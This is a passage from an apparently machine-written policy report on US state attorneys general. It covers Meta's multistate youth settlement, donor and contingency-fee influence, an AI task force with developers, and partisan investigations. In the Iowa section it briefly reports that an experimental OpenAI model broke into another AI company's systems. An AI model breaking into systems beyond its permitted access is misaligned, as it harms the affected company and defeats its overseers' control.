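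Texas announced a separate settlement with Meta on the same day as the joint one. JURIST puts it at more than $1 billion, and AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the two agreements together at about $18 billion. Texas would need about $1.24 billion to match the joint settlement's guaranteed $43 per resident. Its settlement was close to the joint one in value per resident, so settling alone gave Texas no clear advantage, unlike in the Google case. Every state in the joint settlement had the same kind of claims as Texas, and Meta was already facing a jury in a case brought by other states.

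Florida stayed out of the deal altogether, according to *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (Vollers, 2026). It had helped lead the original investigation. Its Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the deal "weak" and said that Meta would not buy off the state for "pennies on the dollar", according to Law360's *AG Says Florida Won't Take Part In Meta's 'Weak' $17B Deal*. Democrats made a similar complaint about Purdue in 2019, but this time a Republican and a Democrat held out for more.

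Florida can now try to copy New Mexico and win more in court. If it negotiates instead, and the equal-treatment clause covers states outside the settlement, Meta will have a reason to offer Florida extra money rather than stricter rules, because any stricter rule would also apply to the other states.

### Objections to the terms

Advocates for children mostly object to the features that Meta can keep. Jennifer King of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI pointed out that the settlement does not restrict infinite scroll, which loads new posts without end. Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, wanted Meta to switch off recommendation algorithms for teenagers by default. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, said the terms rely too heavily on parents. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026),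 the privacy group EPIC called for more action on the data practices behind the harms.

Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, argued for the settlement on the day it appeared, saying that the protections would take effect within months and that families would not have to keep waiting. Alabama's Republican attorney general called the changes more significant and comprehensive than any a court had previously ordered. His claim is hard to reconcile with Torrez's account of the New Mexico order, unless time limits and age checks matter more than the two protections Torrez named.

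Jain's objection is weaker for the time limits than for the feed. The two-hour limit applies to teenagers unless a parent removes it, but they get the feed without an algorithm only if they choose it, and the people who use Instagram most are probably the least likely to do so.

Béjar wants an independent measure of the harm that young people experience, and rules that require Meta to reduce it. The Alabama office replies in part that the auditor and the states will assess both whether Meta has installed the features and how well they work. However, no reported term requires Meta to reduce the harm itself, so it can comply with every rule and still have as many unhappy teenage users as before.

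Privacy groups worry instead that the settlement will do too much. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an online civil-liberties group, told Gioino that the age checks would intrude on all users and limit children's access regardless of their individual needs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has long opposed compulsory age checks for similar reasons. To find the teenagers, a company has to check everyone's age, sometimes with a face scan or an identity document. Gioino also reports that some children have fooled age-estimation software by drawing facial hair on their faces.

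This problem is hard to avoid if the states want the time limits, because Meta can't limit teenagers' use without deciding which users are teenagers. The attorneys general could have reduced the problem by seeking more rules that apply to every user and so need no age check, such as an end to infinite scroll. Those rules would also have cost Meta more, since adults use its platforms too.

AEI focuses on the pressure the settlement puts on Google and TikTok, which were not defendants but must now either pay billions of dollars and change their products or risk a lawsuit by the same states. Dave Sunday, Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, said after the settlement that his office was still pursuing other social media companies. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thinks Meta is trying to move the whole industry to strict age verification. Meta would benefit if its rivals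 had to accept the same costs.

Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, so only a common standard will protect them. This is plausible, and the states have an independent reason to accept it, but it doesn't explain why they made Meta's stricter limits depend on what its competitors do. If one hour a day is better for a 14-year-old than two, it is probably better even when YouTube has no limit. The states seem more likely to have accepted the condition to get Meta's agreement than because they judged it better for children's health.

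AEI also reports criticism that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech if a legislature had required them. Federal judges have blocked several state laws on young people's use of social media for that reason. A consent judgment is less vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than a statute because the company has agreed to the limits. But Google and TikTok have not agreed to any limits, and a law that forced them to match Meta's terms would face the same challenge.

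The size of the payment also drew criticism. Julie Scelfo of Mothers Against Media Addiction, an advocacy group, told Gioino that it was inadequate compared with the tobacco settlement. The guaranteed $12 billion comes to $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. But James Steyer of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, argued that the threat of having to pay a substantial sum had led Meta to settle. Both can be right, since the possible penalties at trial were many times larger than the settlement and Meta paid to remove that risk.

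States will also have to decide how to spend the money. California expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, which the settlement earmarks for preventing or repairing harm to young people from social media. Bonta's office says the legislature and governor will ultimately decide how to spend much of it. The tobacco settlement also left spending to state legislatures and governors, and little of that money went to tobacco prevention.

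Chatbots are the largest gap in AI regulation. According to Gioino, Torrez was drafting a state law to protect children from them before the Oakland trial began. Attorneys general have since made claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT that are similar to those in the Meta case. King told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not get the five to seven years that social media companies had taken to work out how to treat young users.

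## How companies, lawyers and parties gain influence over attorneys general

The Meta settlement, worth about $5.3 billion to the states, gave them a reason to act against Meta's competitors. Most attempts to influence an attorney general are cheaper and less public. Companies give money to the party associations, and law firms offer to run cases for a share of the proceeds. AI developers sit on a task force with the officials who enforce the law against them, and companies ask attorneys general to investigate their competitors. None of this is improper in itself, and some of it helps small offices do their job. The risk is capture, and involving attorneys general from both parties in a case reduces that risk less than one might expect.

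### Donations to the party associations

A company that wants goodwill among attorneys general can give to the Republican Attorneys General Association, to its Democratic counterpart, or to both. Many states limit what a company can give a candidate directly, but a gift to an association isn't tied to any one official. Donors also get to meet attorneys general at the associations' events, which may matter more to them than helping candidates win.

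The two associations spent about the same amount. According to tax filings cited in *Republicans in Strong Position to Win Attorney General Races* (O'Neil, 2026), the Republican association spent $16.6 million from January 2025 to March 2026, and the Democratic association spent $15.9 million. O'Neil writes for the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, and was reporting on a document supplied by the Republican association, but the totals come from the filings. The totals don't show how much of the money came from AI companies.

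A 2014 New York Times investigation by Eric Lipton is the best-known evidence of how access can influence attorneys general. More than 30 states were looking into the advertising of 5-Hour Energy, a caffeinated drink. A lawyer for the company raised the matter with Chris Koster, Missouri's Democratic attorney general, at a Democratic association event at a California hotel, and Koster's office then dropped out. Lipton found similarly close ties between companies and Republican attorneys general. Lawyers for Devon Energy, an oil and gas company, had written most of a letter that Scott Pruitt, Oklahoma's attorney general, sent to federal regulators under his own name.

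The drink company still faced the other states, and Oregon, Vermont and Washington sued it in 2014. A joint case therefore offers some protection against private lobbying, because a company that persuades one attorney general still has to win over the others. Party had nothing to do with that protection here, since Koster and the three attorneys general who sued were all Democrats.

Showing that donations change enforcement in general is much harder. A company under investigation has more reason to give, so gifts and investigations would be correlated even if the gifts had no effect. A convincing study would need donations that rose or fell for reasons unrelated to any case. Purdue's giving, described earlier, shows the difficulty. The party that received more of it was also more willing to accept the company's 2019 offer, but it had other reasons to do so.

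The amounts are also small next to the associations' budgets. Purdue gave the Republican association an average of about $136,000 a year, roughly 1 percent of what the association now spends annually. An association can afford to lose a donor of that size, so Purdue was more likely buying introductions than decisions, though an introduction was all the energy-drink company needed.

Attorneys general in close races probably depend most on association money, but Brenna Bird of Iowa and Kris Kobach of Kansas both sued OpenAI in October 2026, about three weeks before the election. The Republican association's own polling, which O'Neil reported in June, had each of them ahead by only four points. They presumably gave more weight to voters' worries about chatbots and children than to the possible displeasure of AI donors.

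Disclosure is the main safeguard, but it is incomplete. The associations must report their donors to the Internal Revenue Service, while affiliated nonprofits generally don't have to name theirs, and nobody has to report a conversation at a hotel. An attorney general could remove most of the doubt by keeping a public record of contacts with companies under investigation. Such a record would have shown the lawyer's approach to Koster at the time.

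### Private lawyers who work for a share

Law firms that work for contingency fees sometimes propose cases to attorneys general. Douglas Gansler, a former Democratic attorney general of Maryland who now defends companies, said that firms "always shop cases to the AGs", according to Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025). They often do this at conferences, including NAAG's. States' use of such firms grew rapidly with the tobacco suits, and in 2025 Arkansas, Kentucky, Minnesota, Nebraska and Utah used private firms to sue technology companies.

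Small offices have a good argument for getting outside help. Mike Hilgers, Nebraska's Republican attorney general, told Bloomberg Government that his consumer team has six or seven lawyers on a given day, and that small states don't want to put taxpayers' money at risk. Without that help, a company like OpenAI could outlast such an office. Mike Moore's tobacco suit is the strongest precedent.

Florida and Iowa, the two states known to have turned to private law firms for action against OpenAI, both have Republican attorneys general. Florida sued the company in June 2026 with Keller Postman, which earlier represented Texas in its $1.4 billion face-recognition case against Meta, according to the firm's *Florida Files First-in-the-Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Iowa was already looking for lawyers by 29 April, when Bird's chief deputy asked the state's Executive Council, a group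 of senior elected officials, for permission to hire the Los Angeles firm Kibler Fowler & Cave on a contingency fee.

The chief deputy's letter, the Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), gives three reasons: the claims were new and complex, no court had yet decided similar ones, and the case would take extensive resources. The letter predates both the Florida lawsuit and the July incident in which an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Iowa had therefore been preparing for a possible case for three months when it led a 15-state coalition demanding answers from OpenAI about the break-in.

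Iowa law normally requires the state to follow a procurement process before it hires a firm on these terms. The attorney general can skip the process if it isn't feasible, but must explain why in writing. Bird's office wrote only that it was not feasible "under these unique circumstances", without saying what they were. The circumstances may not have been so unusual, because in March the office had asked to hire another firm, Quinn Emanuel, over scam advertisements on Meta's platforms, and had used nearly the same words to describe the suspected misconduct.

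#### What the firm can earn

A separate contract sets the firm's fee, but state law limits it. The Iowa Legislature's *Contracts for legal services* allows a firm at most 25 percent of the first $10 million recovered, 20 percent of the next $5 million, 15 percent of the $5 million after that, 10 percent of the next $5 million, and 5 percent of everything above $25 million. The total can't exceed $50 million, which a firm would reach with a recovery of $930 million. The table applies these limits to several recoveries, two of them real cases from Bloomberg Government.

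| Recovery | Most a firm could earn in Iowa | Actual fee |
|---|---|---|
| $9.5 million (District of Columbia and Google) | $2.4 million, or 25 percent | $1.9 million, or 20 percent |
| $25 million | $4.75 million, or 19 percent | |
| $100 million | $8.5 million, or 8.5 percent | |
| $1.38 billion (Texas and Google) | $50 million, or 3.6 percent | up to $371 million, or 27 percent |

Iowa's limits on contingency fees have little effect except in large cases. Norton Rose Fulbright, the firm in the Texas case, stands to earn more than seven times what Iowa would allow. Its fee could be about eleven times what the two party associations together spent in fifteen months. If money influences which technology companies the states sue, that money is more likely to come from contingency fees than from donations.

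The limits apply to each state's recovery separately, so a firm that represents several states can earn well over $50 million. Suppose the eight states that sued OpenAI in October won $43 per resident, the amount the Meta settlement guarantees. Together they would receive about $987 million. If all eight had Iowa's limits and used the same firm, it could earn about $77 million, including about $10 million from Iowa.

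Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia appear to share a law firm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their complaints contain large identical passages and that the states have the same counsel. The firm is probably Kibler Fowler & Cave, if Iowa hired the one it had asked to hire. Of the eight states, only Arizona has a Democratic attorney general.

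Iowa can also set its limits aside if the attorney general gives 30 days' notice and the Executive Council agrees unanimously. The council did so in 2025 for another firm, Paul Hastings, according to the Executive Council of Iowa's *Executive Council Letter* (2025).

#### Whose case is it?

Kibler Fowler & Cave is a slightly odd choice for a consumer protection case. Its profile in the legal directory Chambers, *Kibler Fowler & Cave LLP*, lists 25 lawyers and eleven specialities, including entertainment, property and cannabis litigation but not consumer protection. Bird's office nevertheless cited the firm's experience in that field as a reason for choosing it. The firm's trial record is a better reason. Benchmark Litigation's *Michael Kibler* credits the managing partner with nearly $300 million in verdicts and settlements for plaintiffs.

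A firm could also have another client that would gain from a case against OpenAI. None of Kibler's listed clients, which include a housebuilder and a hedge fund, has an obvious interest in OpenAI. But lawyers choose what goes into these profiles, so they could leave out a client that competes with the company. This possibility matters more than it would in an ordinary consumer case because Iowa expected the litigation to raise "complex antitrust questions", and competitors often gain directly from antitrust remedies.

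Critics mostly worry that the fee gives a private firm a reason to prefer a large payment to a strict rule, because the firm earns a percentage of the money and nothing from a change in the company's conduct. Marc Zwillinger, who has represented technology companies against attorneys general, told Bloomberg Government that such fees are most troubling in consumer protection cases, where officials are supposed to use their discretion in the interest of justice. The Texas settlement with Google fits this criticism because it brought in a record sum and required no further changes to Google's products.

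One weakness in the criticism is that attorneys general have their own reasons to want large payments. The law professors Margaret Lemos and Max Minzner argued in 2014 that public enforcers often pursue money much as private plaintiffs do, because it can fund their offices and improve their reputations. Ken Paxton would probably have wanted the headlines from a billion-dollar payment whoever wrote the complaint. Another weakness is that the eight states suing OpenAI want more than money. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, they also want data deletion and court orders that could halt advanced AI testing until the company adopts specific safeguards. If OpenAI offers a generous payment in return for dropping those demands, that will test the criticism, because the law firm would have a stake in accepting it.

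Iowa's rules are meant to keep that decision with the state. A government lawyer must have complete control of the case, be able to veto the firm's decisions, and attend every settlement conference. The defendant must be able to contact that lawyer directly, without going through the firm. Only the state can decide whether to settle. The attorney general must post the contract online within five business days and any fee payment within fifteen days. Under the Iowa Attorney General's *Standard Addendum*, the firm pays any other lawyers it brings in out of its own fee.

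These rules are sound in principle, but a supervisor with little time will tend to accept the recommendation of the people who have read the documents. Hilgers's description of his office supports hiring outside lawyers, but it also gives reason to doubt that such an office can supervise them closely. A state can at least check afterwards whether it paid too much. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Contract for Legal Services* requires firms to record their time in tenths of an hour and hand over the records on request, which would let the state calculate what it paid per hour. At $1,000 an hour, the Texas fee would pay for about 185 lawyers working full time for a year.

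Some defendants also scrutinize the attorneys general who sue them. Oregon's attorney general sued the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in 2025, and Coinbase then sued for records of the state's dealings with private lawyers. A company has an interest in embarrassing the office that is suing it, but the records would also be useful to the public.

### A task force with the companies on it

In November 2025, attorneys general Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, announced a national task force on AI. They set it up with OpenAI, Microsoft and other developers through the Attorney General Alliance. People from OpenAI and Microsoft help lead it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025).

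According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *NC and Utah AGs Launch AI Task Force*, the task force aims to identify new problems with AI, develop "basic safeguards" for developers to follow, and provide a standing forum to track the technology. Jackson justified the task force by saying that Congress had not acted and the states could not wait.

There is a sensible case for including the companies, because they know how their systems work and few attorneys general employ anyone who does. A safeguard written without them might be impossible to implement or easy to get around.

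The second aim is the worrying one. If OpenAI helps to write the safeguards and then follows them, it can tell a judge or jury that attorneys general of both parties thought them adequate. A state that claimed the company should have done more would be arguing against a standard set by its own side. This could help the company even if the safeguards were not legally binding.

OpenAI and Microsoft, the two developers that Crowell & Moring names as helping to lead the task force, also have financial ties. In October 2025, a few weeks before the task force was announced, OpenAI gave Microsoft a 27 percent stake in its restructured business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Microsoft therefore has a financial interest in rules that suit OpenAI.

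Law firms differ on what the task force means for their clients. Crowell & Moring thinks it could lead to more coordinated enforcement. Troutman Pepper Locke describes it as a chance for companies to engage with the states early, possibly through something like a "regulatory sandbox", in which a company tries out a product under supervision and lighter rules. Both could be right, and a company that helped design the rules would probably be happy with either outcome.

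So far there is little sign that the partnership has softened enforcement. A month after the announcement, 42 attorneys general sent their joint letter about chatbots, and nine states had sued OpenAI by mid-October 2026. Neither North Carolina nor Utah was among the nine, but that is weak evidence of softer enforcement, since two states picked at random would both be missing from the list about two-thirds of the time. Utah has also hired a private firm to sue TikTok, so Brown is willing to sue technology companies.

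Having a Democrat and a Republican as leaders does not fix the problem with the safeguards, and may make it harder to see, because a bipartisan group looks neutral and neither party has a reason to attack it. Better protections would be to include critics of the companies, publish drafts with the authors' names, and state plainly that following the safeguards is no defence to a lawsuit. Public-records laws cover the attorneys general's offices but usually not a private nonprofit like the Alliance, so the task force would have to publish its papers voluntarily.

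### Competitors asking for action

AI developers also urge attorneys general to act against their competitors. In December 2024 Meta wrote to Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, and urged him to stop OpenAI, which began as a charity, from becoming a for-profit company. The change would make it easier for OpenAI to raise money and compete with Meta. Bonta's office was suing Meta at the time over harm to young users.

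Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and now runs a competing AI business, went further. As well as suing OpenAI himself, he asked Bonta for relator status, which would have let him bring a case on the state's behalf under the attorney general's supervision. Bonta refused. OpenAI reported the refusal to the judge hearing Musk's own lawsuit in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), filed in April of that year. This suggests that an attorney general's decision not to act can also be useful to a company.

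The attorneys general of California and Delaware, both Democrats, did not block OpenAI's restructuring, which was completed in October 2025. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, dismissed their involvement as part of "a hastily arranged deal", Bloomberg Law reported. In 2026 OpenAI used the same tactic against Musk, asking states to investigate him.

An attorney general shouldn't ignore such requests just because they are self-interested. A competitor's motives don't determine whether its claims are true, and competitors understand the industry and often notice misconduct before anyone else does. In the OpenAI case, a consumer organisation with no commercial interest, Public Citizen, had already raised the same question by asking Bonta to look into OpenAI's nonprofit status, and it then used claims from Musk's lawsuit to press him again, according to *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI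 Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*.

An attorney general's office can keep control of the case. Bonta did this by refusing Musk relator status, which left Musk free to argue for himself but not on behalf of California. Publishing the letters also helps, since voters can then see whether an investigation follows a competitor's requests.

### What a mix of parties can check

A bipartisan coalition is most useful against a company that has influence with only one party. Whether or not Purdue's donations had any effect, an all-Republican group would probably have accepted the company's first offer. The protection is weaker when a company donates to both parties' attorneys general associations, as Purdue did, and a company that expects to face a bipartisan coalition has good reason to give equally to both.

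The same reasoning applies to competitors. Musk is a prominent supporter of Republican candidates, and the 15 attorneys general who questioned OpenAI in August were all Republicans, so OpenAI can suggest a connection. The list of names is not evidence that Musk was involved. Arizona's Democratic attorney general, Kris Mayes, has no obvious reason to do Musk a favour, so her decision to sue in October makes the suggestion less plausible for that group.

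Bipartisan participation offers little protection against the influence of contingency-fee counsel, because the same firm can work for both parties. The firm Edelson has worked for Democratic attorneys general in Minnesota and the District of Columbia and for a Republican in Utah, typically for a 20 percent contingency fee. Arizona's suit has the same lawyers as those of the seven Republican states, so the participation of its Democratic attorney general, Kris Mayes, doesn't show whether the firm chose the case for the fee. Eight offices that rely on one firm may also check each other less effectively than if each did its own research.

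Iowa's Executive Council is a rare case where one party has a formal veto over the other's fees. A fee waiver needs every member's consent, so Rob Sand, the state auditor and the council's only Democrat in 2025, could have blocked the one for Paul Hastings, but the council granted it. Sand may have had good reasons to agree, since a large firm might not have taken the case at Iowa's usual rates. But the veto protects the public only if its holder is willing to use it, and an official from the other party can want the settlement money just as much.

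## When a partisan motive weakens a case

An attorney general can go after a political opponent without any donor or law firm suggesting it, and some do so from conviction, others because their voters like it. The target nearly always complains that the case is political, but this only occasionally helps in court. Since 2023, two nonprofits from opposite sides of American politics have used the First Amendment to hold up an attorney general's investigation. Companies accused of misleading their customers have mostly failed with similar arguments.

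### What a threat is worth to a company

A company deciding whether to settle has to guess whether the state will go to trial, whether the state would win, and whether the same people will still be running the office by then. These guesses multiply:

expected award = T × S × W × A

T is the chance that the attorney general is willing to go to trial, S is the chance that the case survives any election before trial, W is the chance that the state wins, and A is the award if it wins.

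In a hypothetical case worth $1 billion, an attorney general with no political stake has a 50 percent chance of going to trial and a 50 percent chance of winning there, and any successor would continue the case. The expected award is $250 million. A more partisan attorney general is more likely to go to trial (80 percent) but less likely to persuade the judge (40 percent), which raises the expected award to $320 million. If there is also a 50 percent chance that the other party takes the office before the trial and drops the case, the expected award falls to $160 million. With these numbers, a partisan motive strengthens the threat unless an election could end the case before trial. A coalition drawn from both parties mainly improves S, the chance that the case survives a change of office, because a single election can't end the case.

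Courts and the public care whether a case is really about the law, although judges seldom have to decide that. A fraud suit can succeed whatever the attorney general hoped to gain from it. The main exception is when an official uses the office to punish speech.

### Media Matters and Texas

Media Matters for America is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that monitors conservative media. On 16 November 2023 its reporter Eric Hananoki published an article about advertisements that had appeared next to pro-Nazi posts on X, Elon Musk's social media platform. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit". Stephen Miller, an adviser to Donald Trump, posted on X that there were many conservative state attorneys general, and Missouri's, Andrew Bailey, replied that his team was looking into it. X sued Media Matters on 20 November. The same day, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation of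 Media Matters under his state's consumer protection law.

Paxton's civil investigative demand to Media Matters covered the group's funding for its work on X, its dealings with advertisers, and its documents about Musk's purchase of the company. His press release called the group a "radical anti-free speech organization". Media Matters, which has no significant ties to Texas, sued him in Washington for retaliation.

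In *Media Matters for America v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit explained that a plaintiff claiming retaliation for speech must prove that the First Amendment protected the plaintiff's conduct, that the official's response was enough to deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again, and that the protected speech caused the response. The trial judge found causation in Paxton's press release, his descriptions of the group, and his appeals to other attorneys general to investigate it. As evidence of deterrence, sworn statements showed that editors had declined to publish two of Hananoki's articles and that outside groups had cut back their work with Media Matters.

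The judge blocked the demand in 2024, and the appeals court upheld the order on 30 May 2025. Paxton's publicity may therefore have kept him from getting the documents he would have needed to prove deception.

The decision is a weaker precedent than it looks. Paxton did not dispute in the trial court that his investigation was retaliatory, and he argued too late that nobody can sue over a retaliatory investigation. An attorney general who contested those points from the start would be harder to beat. Judge Karen Henderson, a Republican appointee, agreed only with the result. Texas needed a state judge's order to enforce its demand, so she thought Media Matters had inflicted most of the harm on itself by cutting back its reporting early. The only injury she counted was the loss of its partner groups.

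Paxton had earlier sent Twitter, as X was then called, a similar demand after it banned Trump. A different appeals court rejected Twitter's retaliation claim in 2022 because the company had described the effect on its speech too vaguely.

The ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* reports that courts also blocked Missouri's investigation of Media Matters. It then describes a federal demand for documents in 2025, which a judge blocked too. Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* reports that two appeals judges left that block in place, while the third called the evidence of retaliation "sparse". Democratic presidents appointed the first two, and Trump appointed the third. Judges, too, may disagree about motive along party lines.

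### First Choice and New Jersey

First Choice Women's Resource Centers is a religious nonprofit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. In 2022 the state's Democratic attorney general, Matthew Platkin, set up a "Reproductive Rights Strike Force", which accused groups like First Choice of giving women misleading information. In 2023 he subpoenaed 28 categories of documents from First Choice. One category would have revealed the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of everyone who had donated by any means other than one particular web page.

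Platkin said he wanted to ask a sample of First Choice's donors whether the group had misled them about its work. He had some grounds for asking, since a state inquiry had found that some of the group's pages for clients and donors obscured its opposition to abortion, according to the ABA Journal. However, First Choice denies wrongdoing, and the state had received no complaints about it from the public.

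In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), decided on 29 April 2026, all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that First Choice could sue in federal court over a demand for its donors' names. They reasoned that such a demand discourages people from giving as soon as it arrives and for as long as it is outstanding, and that this harm was enough to let the lawsuit proceed. Two lower courts had dismissed it because no state judge had yet ordered First Choice to hand anything over.

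The Court relied on freedom of association, a right it had used in 1958 to stop Alabama's attorney general from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. Under those precedents a state has to justify a demand for private donors' names even when its motives are good, so a target can win without proving malice. The Court did not apply the retaliation test or decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

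The attorneys general did not simply line up by party. Twenty Democrats defended New Jersey's position in a brief that State AG Report's *Democratic AGs Urge SCOTUS to Back States' Investigative Authority* describes as a defence of the states' power to issue such demands. Nineteen Republicans, led by Florida, filed a brief that the Court lists separately from those supporting either side. Most of the nineteen presumably sympathised with First Choice, which the Trump administration backed, but they were probably thinking of their own subpoenas.

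Platkin had left office by the time of the ruling. The next day his successor, Jennifer Davenport, also a Democrat, asked a state judge to restart the state's case over the subpoena (Bloomberg Law, *NJ Seeks to Advance Pregnancy Center Probe Despite SCOTUS Ruling*, 2026). First Choice's lawyers accused her of trying to get ahead of the federal court (Alliance Defending Freedom, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, 2026). In June they filed a new request for an order blocking the subpoena (Bloomberg Government, *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling*, 2026), this time arguing that the demand was retaliatory (Law360, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Platkin*). More than two years after issuing the subpoena, the state was still in court over whether it could enforce it.

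First Choice's evidence also offers a little evidence of how partisanship affects trust. Several donors told the court anonymously that they would have been less likely to give if they had known that an official hostile to their cause might learn their names. They were the plaintiff's own supporters, so their statements don't show how voters in general see attorneys general of the other party, but for a charity, its supporters' fears were the injury that mattered.

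Other targets have since used similar language. In November 2026 West Virginia's Republican attorney general withdrew a subpoena to the education fund of a citizen action group, which had called the investigation a threat to free speech, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *West Virginia attorney general drops subpoena of advocacy group's education fund* (2026).

### Why most consumer protection suits survive

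Technology companies hoped to benefit from First Choice's case. NetChoice, a trade group for internet businesses, filed a brief supporting First Choice, arguing that attorneys general can use their powers to bully speakers they dislike. But an ordinary company accused of deceiving its customers has a much weaker claim than a charity or a news organisation.

The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, so a company can't usually point to protected speech that provoked the investigation. A motive unrelated to speech doesn't support a retaliation claim either. Paxton investigated a critic of Musk and has since sued OpenAI. The Texas Tribune describes OpenAI's chief executive as one of Musk's top competitors. If Paxton had sued to help Musk's business, that would be a good reason to vote against him, but the suit would not be retaliation for anything OpenAI had said.

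It is also hard to prove that a partisan motive caused a state to act when the state has another obvious reason. An attorney general may dislike a company and also have complaints about it from parents. The company would have to convince a judge that the dislike mattered more. That is harder if officials from both parties have sued over the same conduct, as Arizona's Democratic attorney general and seven Republicans did in suing OpenAI.

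The choice of court also matters. Under *Younger v. Harris*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision, federal judges generally stay out of certain state enforcement cases that are already under way, a practice called abstention. Letitia James, New York's Democratic attorney general, had campaigned on investigating Trump, and he asked a federal court to stop her inquiry into his business. The judge abstained, according to Above the Law's *Federal Judge Yeets Trump LOLsuit Against NY Attorney General Into The Sun*. James later won her fraud case at trial, though an appeals court threw out the financial penalty in 2025. In a Hawaii consumer protection case published by FindLaw, the defendants argued that the suit was not really the state's own, and the federal trial judge also abstained.

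First Choice avoided this obstacle partly because New Jersey never argued that the federal courts should abstain. First Choice had also sued two days before its deadline for producing documents, ahead of the state's own suit. A company following its example would have to sue at the subpoena stage, and it may still fail. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that the Supreme Court left open whether recipients with no donors to protect can sue merely because the state threatens to enforce its demand. A developer that receives a request for its chatbot's safety tests is in that position. It would have a stronger basis for suing if the state requested its communications with political allies.

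### The climate suits and the states that oppose them

The longest partisan fight over these powers concerns oil companies. In 2016 Exxon sued Maura Healey, the Democratic attorney general of Massachusetts, to stop her from investigating whether it had misled the public about climate change, and later added New York's attorney general to the suit. Exxon said both attorneys general wanted to silence one side of a policy debate. Paxton's office backed the company with a brief arguing that using an investigative demand to silence a company "harms everyone". Nine years later, the D.C. Circuit quoted that brief against him.

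In 2018, a federal judge dismissed Exxon's suit against the two attorneys general. They had appeared at a press conference on climate policy, but the judge read their statements as a sign that they believed Exxon had committed fraud. Politicians' public enthusiasm for a case evidently does not always defeat it. New York took Exxon to trial in 2019 over what the company had told investors and lost on the facts, because the judge found that the state had not proved its claims.

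Democratic attorneys general in California, Connecticut, Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont had sued oil and gas companies under consumer protection law (Morath 2024), and Honolulu's city government had brought a similar suit. In May 2024, nineteen Republican attorneys general asked the US Supreme Court to halt this litigation, arguing that the claims were really federal and that the states bringing them were trying to set national policy. The Court declined to hear the nineteen states' case in March 2025, with two justices dissenting.

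Even an unsuccessful attempt like this can change the bargaining. A company denying wrongdoing can quote other attorneys general in its defence. It also learns which states are unlikely ever to sue, which makes a national settlement worth less to it. The opioid distributors paid billions because they could settle with nearly every state at once. An oil company facing suits from a handful of Democratic states would gain less by settling, and it may prefer to fight the suits one by one and hope for a favourable ruling.

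But the opposition does not reduce what any one state can win. California sues under California law, and Alabama has no say in it. Resistance from industry has not slowed California much either. Two plastics trade groups asked a federal court in Washington to block subpoenas from Rob Bonta, the state's Democratic attorney general, on First Amendment grounds. A judge there had sided with Media Matters a few months earlier, but the court refused the trade groups' request on 11 September 2024. Twelve days later, Bonta sued Exxon for misleading the public about recycling.

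### Can a one-party case be the stronger threat?

A single-party coalition can arguably help a case. Attorneys general who agree with each other don't need to water down a complaint to keep colleagues on board, and they can move quickly, as Democrats did against Trump's birthright citizenship order. Cases against companies are slower, and among the larger ones, single-party suits have not reached a result noticeably faster than bipartisan ones.

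| Case | Who sued | Lawsuit to result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search | 11 Republicans, with the US Justice Department | 46 months | Won at trial |
| Google, search | 38 attorneys general from both parties | 44 months | Won at trial |
| Google, location and other privacy claims | Texas alone | 40 months | $1.375 billion settlement |
| Meta, young users | Coalition from both parties | 34 months | Settlement worth at least $12 billion |
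| Exxon, climate risk | New York alone | 14 months | Lost at trial |

Five cases can't settle much, and the courts' schedules explain part of the timing. The two Google search cases shared a trial, so the Republicans' two-month head start gained them no time. Any advantage in speed probably comes before a suit is filed. The Meta coalition took almost two years to go from opening its investigation to filing suit, and it spent part of that time keeping more than 40 offices together. A single office doesn't have to do that, and New Mexico, acting alone, got a verdict against Meta five months before the coalition settled.

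The best evidence for the argument is the nine governments, all with Democratic attorneys general, that held out longest against Purdue. Party agreement kept them together until a judge accepted their legal argument, and the Sacklers then raised their offer sharply. The ruling probably mattered more than their unity, since the larger, almost entirely Democratic group that refused the Sacklers' first offer had won little extra cash in mediation.

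## State laws that apply to frontier AI developers

The laws an attorney general can use against an AI developer depend on the state. All 51 attorneys general can use general laws, such as bans on deceptive business practices. California, New York and Illinois also have laws about catastrophic risks from the most capable models, and Texas has a different kind of AI law. Charity law has arguably produced the strictest safety conditions so far, but only for OpenAI.

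### General law

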